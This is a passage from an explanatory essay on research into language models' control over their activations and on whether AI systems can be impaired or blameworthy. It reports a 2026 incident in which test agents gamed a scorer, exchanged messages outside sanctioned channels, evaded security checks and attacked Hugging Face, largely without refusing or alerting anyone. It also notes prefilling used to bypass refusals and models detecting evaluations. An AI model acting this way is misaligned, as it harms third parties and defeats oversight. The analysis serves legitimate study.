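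In August 2026, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reported a different result in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*. They used Lindsey's copying task on 25 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and inspect. In most of them, the instruction "do not think about" brought the concept's activation back to roughly its level when nobody had mentioned it.

Part of the explanation lies in how they measured it. Kowalski and colleagues built their concept vectors as Lindsey did, but then used the *projection* of the activations onto the vector, which is the cosine multiplied by the length of the activations:

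$$p = \lVert a \rVert \cos(a, v)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a token's activations have length 20 and a cosine of 0.20 without an instruction. Under "do not think about", the length falls to 16 and the cosine rises to 0.25. The forbidden word has become stronger by Lindsey's measure, the cosine, but is unchanged by the other measure, the projection, which is 4 in both cases.

This happened in the later layers of at least one real model, Google's Gemma 3 27B. Under "do not think about", the cosine stayed above the no-instruction level, but the activations became shorter, which brought the projection close to that level. Lindsey's measure would therefore have shown a leftover in this model too. Shorter activations also reduce the projection onto every other concept, so in such a case it is doubtful that the model has removed the forbidden word in particular.

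The studies also summarised their readings differently. Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial if the target ranked first at any layer and on any token, so a brief appearance was enough. Kowalski and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the sentence and, for each model, reported the layer where suppression worked best. This second method can easily miss traces of the word that the first would detect, especially if they are strong on only a few tokens. Kowalski and colleagues themselves found that what remained of a forbidden concept was strongest on punctuation and on words like "the".

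They also used different baselines. Lindsey compared the forbidden word with unrelated words in the same trial, while Kowalski and colleagues compared it with the same word in a trial without an instruction. One group tested Claude and the other tested open-weight models, so some of the disagreement may be a real difference between models.

### How finely open-weight models can adjust a concept

Kowalski and colleagues also wanted to know how much control the models had beyond turning a concept up or down. Their models came from seven families and ranged from 4 billion to 744 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Each copied 50 sentences under instructions about ten concepts, such as bread and deserts. For most measures they reported an effect size, $d'$:

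$$d' = \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{instruction}} - \bar{p}_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{none}}}$$

$d'$ is the change in the average projection, divided by how much the projection normally varies from one sentence to another ($s_{\text{none}}$). A $d'$ of 6 means the instruction raised the average projection by six times that variation.

The table gives results for six of the models. "Raise" is the effect of telling the model to "think about" the concept. "Lower" is how far "do not think about" reduced the concept below its no-instruction level, so a negative figure means the concept stayed above that level. For "order", the researchers asked for thinking "at intensity" 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4, and a score of 1 means the four levels were always in the right order. "Timing" is how well the model confined the concept to the beginning, middle or end of the sentence when told to.

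| Model | Raise | Lower | Order | Timing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 4.82 | 0.538 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.78 | 4.97 | 0.386 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 3.44 | 0.351 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 2.32 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.136 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.059 |

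Most models could raise a concept far more than they could lower it. In 24 of the 25 models, the figure for lowering was within 0.6 of zero, and in six it was negative even at the most favourable layer. But a concept that nobody has mentioned is already nearly absent, so there may be little to remove.

The models had only coarse control over where the concept appeared. They did best when told to think of it at the end of the sentence, but they missed the starting and stopping points by wide margins. None could confine it to punctuation, to adjectives, or to a chosen layer (the best $d'$ for layers was 0.054).

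The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the measures in the table with two others, which measure how well a model confines the concept to a layer and how well it sustains the concept on every kind of word. The score is useful for ranking models, but Llama's 0.538 doesn't mean that it has about half of complete control, because Kowalski and colleagues set the top of the scale for three of the six measures just above the best result they found. Size did not predict the score, and within most families the newer models did worse.

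Gemma 3 27B was also given a harder task than copying, which was to factor polynomials while thinking about a concept. As the problems became harder, its accuracy fell from 96 to 11 per cent. The concept stayed above its usual level, though on the hardest problems the effect was no longer clearly different from zero. Thinking about the concept did not make the answers worse. People are worse at suppressing a thought when another task occupies them, but this experiment doesn't show whether models are too, because the model was only told to think about the concept, never to avoid thinking about it.

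No one seems to have trained these models to control their activations. Kowalski and colleagues examined saved versions of two Olmo models from different stages of training. The overall score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 in the finished models. Models probably develop the ability as they learn to use language and follow instructions.

### Control without a named word

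In all these tests the instruction contains the word, so the model does not have to find the concept for itself. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, gave models a score to change instead of a word. The idea comes from *neurofeedback*, in which people watch a signal from their own brains, sometimes the firing of a single neuron, and learn to change it.

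Baldelli and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over whether language models can control their own activations. Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that models could write sentences that produced a requested pattern in their activations. Aoki and colleagues objected that a model could infer which sentences to write from the examples it had seen, without any access to its activations. When they had models repeat a fixed sentence instead, they found no reliable control.

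Baldelli and colleagues ran both kinds of test. They told the model to raise or lower a score, which they computed from its activations and showed to it after each sentence. They used 42 different scores. Some measured a recognisable quality such as positive or negative sentiment, but most, such as how sharply the activations changed direction from token to token, had no obvious connection with meaning. A range of 100 points covered nearly all the scores that ordinary sentences produce. For comparison, the researchers also ran sessions in which they showed the model random scores.

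Five models first wrote their own sentences. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen 3.5 27B by 11, while the other three had moved theirs by at most one point. But sentences written by Gemma and Qwen also moved other models' scores by similar amounts. The two models had probably learned which sentences scored well, as Aoki and colleagues had suspected.

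In the second test, ten models had to give the same sentence at every turn, so they could no longer succeed by choosing their words. Seven showed no control. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B showed some, but their scores under "raise" and "lower" were at most 2 points apart. The effect was about a tenth as large as in the first test, though consistent enough that it was unlikely to be due to chance. Telling the models how the researchers computed the score rarely helped.

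A model that does well at one kind of control may fail at the other. Qwen 3.5 9B had the third-highest overall score in the tests by Kowalski and colleagues, but it was one of the seven models that could not move a number. Qwen 3.6 27B had the third-lowest score but was one of the three that could. Following an instruction about bread may therefore draw on the model's ordinary ability to use the word "bread" and require little access to its own activations.

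Models also have trouble controlling the reasoning they write out before answering, according to a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues that Kowalski and colleagues cite.

### What the measurements leave open

These experiments show that an instruction can change a model's activations while its output stays the same. It is less clear that the model is exercising self-control. Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism in which the model marks a word as more or less worth attending to, and later steps carry more or less of it forward. Models may have acquired this mechanism because people often tell them what to write about. Lindsey also says the result may not require any awareness of internal states. Other experiments in the same paper test for that awareness more directly, including one that inserts a word into the model's response.

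When people control themselves, they usually hold back something they are inclined to do, as John, the impulsive house buyer, does when he holds his tongue with his boss. Claude had no known inclination to think about aquariums until Lindsey mentioned them. The promise of a reward does little to change this. The children who suppressed their tics received real tokens, whereas Claude was only told that a reward would follow, and it may have treated that sentence as a rewording of the instruction.

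A word's signal can be weaker after "don't think" than after "think" without any suppression, if "think" amplifies the word and "don't think" does not. To rule this out, researchers need to compare "don't think" with a bare mention of the word, as Gurnee and colleagues did. In their tests, the signal was almost the same after "don't think" as after a bare mention, and only calling the word irrelevant clearly reduced it.

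Some of the trace that a forbidden word leaves in a model may even help the model obey. Gurnee and colleagues used sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked the model to name either the implied country or a different one. When they removed the lens's direction for "France" at fairly early layers, the model could still name France when asked, but it became about five times as likely to name France when told to name a different country. Not saying a word is different from not thinking about it, but a model may need some record of the word to do either.

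Gurnee and colleagues compare the leftover trace of the word to the white bear effect in people. The comparison is loose because they measured the trace while the instruction was in force, whereas the best-supported finding about people is that the thought returns more often after the instruction ends.

It is also unclear how much of a model's representation of a concept these instructions affect. When Gurnee and colleagues split up concept vectors made by Lindsey's method, the part that the lens can read accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a typical vector, but it had most of the influence on what the model said it was thinking of. In another test, they showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. A separate measure of how the model represented the code, with the lens's part removed, hardly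 changed, although real Python code changed it a great deal. The instruction seems to have added a label while the model went on processing the code as JavaScript.

The findings may not hold for the newest models. The latest model Lindsey tested was Claude Opus 4.1, and Gurnee and colleagues tested these instructions mainly on the later Claude 4.5 models. The other two studies include models from 2026, but only open-weight ones. Outside researchers cannot record a closed model's activations without the company's permission, so much of the evidence about the strongest systems must come from the companies that sell them.

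Earlier results are a poor guide to what those systems would do. In Lindsey's tests, newer Claude models showed a smaller gap between "think" and "don't think" instructions, and in Kowalski and colleagues' tests, newer open-weight models tended to score lower. But in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, larger models tended to be better at holding a concept in mind on request. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control in newer models may now take forms that their measures miss, such as activity in the small part of the activations that the Jacobian lens reads.

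## Whether an AI system could count as impaired

Language models have only coarse control over their activations, but people are seldom excused merely because they cannot control their thoughts. To decide whether a model could have anything like an excuse, we need cases in which its conduct went wrong. Two findings from Anthropic come close to such cases. In one, Claude writes that a word in its reply was an accident. In the other, Claude works out the right answer to a problem but keeps writing a different one.

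### A word that Claude did not choose

Users of some language models can write the start of the model's reply, a technique called *prefilling*. The model then continues as though the words were its own. People use prefilling to bypass refusals, so companies train models to detect out-of-character replies and abandon them.

Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. When Lindsey then asked whether Claude had meant to say it, Claude typically answered that it was an accident. That was true, and it is a better answer than Davidson could give about a tic, because Claude had not produced the word at all. Similarly, a man needs no excuse if someone seizes his hand and hits a third person with it, because he has not hit anybody.

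Lindsey then repeated the exchange but added the concept vector for "bread" to Claude's activations while it processed the sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude now accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, though in this example the reason was so strained that Claude then backed away from it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the injection made Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 disown the word less often. Neither injecting an unrelated word's vector nor injecting the right vector after the prefilled word had this effect. This suggests that Claude's answer depends partly on a record of what it had been about to say.

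Nothing was wrong with Claude in the first version of the experiment. In the second, Lindsey had tampered with the record, and Claude took responsibility for a word Lindsey had chosen. People can make the same mistake. In 1996 the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, and 69 per cent of the students signed a confession and 9 per cent invented details to support it. A model's statement about whether it meant something is therefore some evidence, but anyone who can alter the model's activations may be able to reverse the statement.

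### Reports of interference

Models are even less reliable at identifying what is interfering with them. In another experiment, Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. But after one injection of "ocean", Claude said "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" while denying that it had noticed anything.

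Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected concepts into two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and measured separately whether the models noticed something and whether they named the right concept. Across 821 concepts, Qwen claimed to notice something in 4 to 54 per cent of its usable replies, depending on the layer injected, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14 per cent. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 75 per cent of the time. The wrong guesses had no evident connection with the injected concepts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is.

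At many layers, it is doubtful that Qwen even noticed the injection, because it was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. At one of the layers where the evidence was better, under a strong injection, it also said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think that part of the effect is real, because Qwen reported injected thoughts in itself more often than it made either of those claims.

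They compare their results with a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often explain their behaviour by inventing plausible causes. Like Bert Stone's "whoosh", a model's report of interference may show that something happened, but not which ability failed or whether the failure led to the act, so it needs support from other evidence.

### The answer Claude kept writing

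Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing published in February 2026, describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers as it reasons in writing. In the printed example, the model is finding the area of a triangle. It reaches −½S = −12, which makes S equal to 24, but then writes 48. It corrects itself but writes 48 again. It writes "I JUST TYPED 48 AGAIN", suggests that a demon has possessed it, repeats the correct calculation, and gives 48 as its final answer.

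Anthropic had caused this by mistake during reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good answers. The answer key wrongly listed 48 for this problem, and the model seems to have memorised that answer while still being able to calculate the right one. Researchers traced its final "48" to an internal feature that makes the model more likely to say 48. This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. A second tool, which translates the model's activations into words, gave descriptions such as "the standard answer is 48."

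If we take the transcript at face value, Claude knew the right answer and tried to give it, but could not do so reliably. The impairment was between calculating the answer and writing it. Few human defendants who rely on a control test have evidence this clear, because nobody can look inside Lyons's brain for a feature that represents forging the prescription.

But we should hesitate to say that Claude was struggling against something alien. The same training produced both its ability to calculate and the memorised answer, so it is not obvious why only the ability should count as Claude's own. Claude protested that the answer was 24, as it had calculated, but a model trained on human writing might produce such protests without any struggle behind them. Anthropic found a feature for panic active during answer thrashing, but the same feature was active in many other long stretches of reasoning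 in which the model expressed no distress.

Anthropic also asked Claude about the phenomenon. One instance (a separate run of the model) described it as "a conflict between what you compute and what you're compelled to do" and as possibly involving suffering. This is weak evidence because the instance was interpreting the phenomenon in general, not recalling an episode of its own.

Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary trial use and does not expect it to be common outside training. It had seen similar behaviour in Opus 4.5, and its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also has a section on answer thrashing.

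### Agents that joined an attack, and agents that did not

Unlike writing 48 for 24, which harmed nobody, the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, damaged a third party's security. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

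METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that most of the agents were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could get a passing mark on exercises they could not solve.

Many of the other 500 agents probably never had to choose whether to join, because they had stopped running before the attack or started after it. According to METR, the 700 were the vast majority of the agents using the message board at the time. That the 500 didn't join is therefore weak evidence that the agents could resist joining. METR describes only one agent that refused to take part at all, after concluding that the activity was malicious.

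A few other agents partly held back. One obtained a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It did not use the credential for that because of the ethical risk, but it continued the attack. Another considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. One vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate an outsider, and the agent that had suggested it seems to have dropped the idea. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely made much difference. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

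The same agents often held back for one another. They developed rules under which one agent could own a piece of work and others could put it on hold or veto it. When a shared file disappeared, one agent had a copy but was not supposed to replace the file, because it belonged to another agent. It checked how long others had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file only when nobody objected. The rules did not always work. For example, another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Still, many agents could evidently wait and follow a rule, and they did so far more often for the group than for Hugging Face.

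They also changed their methods to get past automated security checks. A court would normally treat that as a sign of control, as it would if a thief waited for a policeman to leave before stealing.

The single outright refusal is harder to interpret than a person's would be. If one of Lyons's neighbours had refused to forge a prescription, we would learn little about Lyons, because people differ. Two agents running on the same model share every parameter, so if one refuses, the model is at least capable of producing a refusal. But a model usually generates each token partly at random, so the refusal may have been luck, in which case it wouldn't show that the model had any control over whether it refused.

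The agents also did not all run on the same model. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and names an internal OpenAI model as the main one involved. Unless we know which model the refusing agent ran on, we cannot use its refusal to judge the model that did most of the attacking. METR may also have missed some refusals, since it relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts and warns that these tools are often unreliable.

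### Running the same decision again

The majority in *Lyons* thought nobody could identify an irresistible impulse. No court can put Lyons back at the pharmacy counter with different reasons and watch what he does, but a developer can do something close to this with an AI agent. The developer can save everything the agent had read and written up to the moment it joined the attack, start many copies from that point, and change one thing.

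Suppose OpenAI ran 200 copies under each of five conditions. These figures are invented.

| What the developer adds | Copies that join, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| nothing | 180 |
| an irrelevant sentence | 178 |
| a warning that the attack could disrupt hospitals | 170 |
| a promise that failing the exercise will not matter | 90 |
| an order to leave Hugging Face alone | 12 |

We can measure the effect of a reason $r$ as the fall in the share of copies that join:

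$$\Delta_r = p_0 - p_r$$

Here $p_0$ is the share that joins when the developer adds nothing, and $p_r$ is the share that joins when the developer adds the reason. For the order, the effect is 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. For the warning about hospitals, it is only 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. With $n$ copies in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_r(1-p_r)}{n}}$$

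which comes to about 0.03 for the warning, so the small effect could easily be due to chance. An agent with these results could refrain, since it nearly always did so when ordered to. It would also be strikingly insensitive to harm to other people.

The developer could also vary the strength of a reason. Fischer and Ravizza require a person to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, so more copies should refrain as the predicted harm gets worse. If only a catastrophe made any difference, the agent would resemble Mele's agoraphobic, Fred, who leaves his house only when it is on fire.

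Runs in which the developer changes nothing are less informative, for a reason the philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave in 2000. He imagined God returning the universe a thousand times to the moment before a woman called Alice either lies or tells the truth. If she told the truth in about half of the replays, he thought, what she did in any one of them would look like chance. In the invented example, the 20 copies that refuse with no new reason may differ from the other 180 only by luck. The test shows control only if refusals become more common when the reasons against joining get stronger.

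METR has asked for powers to investigate along these lines. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether an agent would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

Rerunning a decision would still miss a good deal because the agent might detect that it was being tested. Like a thief beside a policeman, an agent that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass because it knew it was being watched. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a test scenario about blackmail and found signs in its activations, at very high rates, that it recognised the evaluation, even when its written reasoning did not mention one.

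The other agents are also hard to reproduce, because a saved copy of the message board would contain what they had written, but they would not reply to anything new. An explicit order may set off a different process, such as a habit of obedience from training, instead of the one that led the agent to join. Fischer and Ravizza said much the same about Fred's escape from the fire. Even a thermostat responds differently when its circumstances change, so the test cannot show that an agent understands why attacking a company is wrong.

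### The conditions for accountability

We can now put the seven earlier questions about accountability to both cases.

| Question | Claude writing 48 | The agents that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Could it recognise the reasons against the act? | yes, it calculated 24 | often |
| Could it have acted on those reasons? | only briefly | probably, but untested |
| Did the act express what it judged or cared about? | apparently not | it fitted their stated aims |
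| Did it have a reasonable alternative? | yes | yes, they could have failed the exercise |
| Could it have taken an earlier precaution? | no | perhaps, by not using the message board |
| Which ability failed? | giving the answer it had calculated | none that we can identify |
| Was the failure limited? | yes, often to problems with a wrong answer key | unknown |

The evidence on the first question is what the systems wrote. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its exercise. A person who wrote that would know he was exceeding his instructions. It is less clear that a model understands why this matters. It may know that the attack is wrong without that understanding, and whether this is enough to count as "knowing" is disputed under the M'Naghten rules.

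Prior fault hardly applies to either system. A driver with epilepsy remembers his last seizure and can decide not to drive. Claude did not choose its answer key, and an agent normally starts a new task with no memory of the last one, so it cannot learn that it tends to go wrong, and somebody else would have to take precautions for it.

To answer the third question, we need to know which agent it is about. In Anthropic's interviews with Opus 4.6, each instance said it identified more with itself than with the model in general. If the agent is the instance, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face no longer exist. If it is the model, the same agent may have both joined the attack and refused to join, which is similar to the position Grimsley's lawyers said she was in.

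### Impaired, unimpaired or exempt

The best argument that an AI system can be impaired comes from answer thrashing, because we know what failed and what caused it. In 2010, the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy argued in "The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities" that an AI system can be criminally liable if it meets the external and mental elements of an offence, whether or not it has any moral sense. He then asked whether a malfunctioning system might have a defence like insanity, and whether one infected with a virus might have a defence like coercion or intoxication.

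The agents in the July incident would have trouble using Hallevy's defence. Their training may well have made them persistent enough to carry on when they should have stopped, but everyone's character has causes, and we do not excuse a ruthless salesman because his first employer rewarded ruthlessness. The agents would need to show that training had damaged their ability to respond to reasons, as the wrong answer key damaged Claude's ability to write 24.

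The case for calling the agents unimpaired is stronger. They made plans, divided up work, waited when a rule required it, and gave up one course of action when another agent objected. In 2025 Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychologist, argued that some agents built on language models have "functional free will" because they have goals, face real alternatives and control their actions according to their intentions. On this view the agents look much like people who notice that they are doing wrong but carry on because everyone else is, and such people have no excuse.

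Martela's conditions concern how an agent produces its behaviour, and an agent could meet them without being an appropriate target for blame. The third position, that AI systems are exempt, starts from this point. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are not moral agents because they are not sentient. She thought that a being that has never felt pain or pleasure cannot understand what it means to hurt someone, and so cannot be morally answerable for it.

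Courts do convict companies, which have no feelings of their own, but a company has directors who can understand the charge and money to pay a fine. An agent that OpenAI has shut down has neither, and it cannot apologise, make amends or remember what it did. Véliz's premise is also uncertain, because there is no agreed test for sentience in a machine. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 gave a 15 to 20 per cent probability that it is conscious, but a model's statements about itself can hardly settle the question.

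Exempting AI systems from blame, rather than excusing them, is the most defensible position for now. Excusing a system implies that we could ordinarily blame it, which nobody has shown. If someone does show this, evidence about a system's control will matter to blame as it does for people. Until then, that evidence can still help us decide whether a system is safe to use and find out what its makers did wrong.

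### Developers and deployers

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its chatbot's mistake by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called the airline's argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered it to pay. Hallevy would not have excused the airline either, since he thought an AI system's liability should be added to that of the people behind it.

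An excuse for the system can count against its developer. Claude could say that a wrong answer key made it write 48, but Anthropic was responsible for the key. Similarly, if OpenAI argued that training had left its agents unable to stop, it would be describing a fault in its own work.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*, because their makers can no longer predict or control the machines' behavior well enough to be fairly blamed for it. The gap is narrower than it looks, since a person can be at fault for a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. For example, the owner of a dog that has bitten people can be at fault for not keeping it on a lead, even if he could not know whom it would bite next.

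OpenAI had some warning of this sort. Greenblatt reports, from OpenAI's account, that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. That made further unauthorised communication foreseeable. The earlier use of message boards is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company. The investigation's agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, so we cannot determine from its findings whether OpenAI was negligent.

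On Hart's view, a court should ask whether OpenAI was able to take the precautions a reasonable developer takes. A large AI company could hardly claim that it was unable to check whether its exercises were solvable or whether its agents could reach one another. The BBC was in a similar position over Davidson's slur, since it knew what might happen and controlled the broadcast.

Responsibility should depend on what each party could have done. Suppose an engineering firm uses a model to calculate loads, and the model gives a figure that contradicts its own working. Only the developer could have found the mistake in the training data. But the firm decided how far to trust the model, and it could have had an engineer check the figure before construction. In the July incident, OpenAI had both roles because it had trained the models and was running them.

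The law can make a developer pay for harm its system causes even if the developer took every reasonable precaution. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and it lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. The philosopher Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that developers should also take moral responsibility for harms that are not their fault, because their work ties them to what their systems do. Williams's lorry driver feels a similar responsibility for the child he ran over.

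Some useful precautions would take little effort. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing, and none did. One decided that reporting was not its task, and others saw no one they could tell. A developer could give every agent a way to report misconduct, tell it that it may leave an impossible exercise unsolved, and then rerun old decisions to see whether either change makes agents stop.
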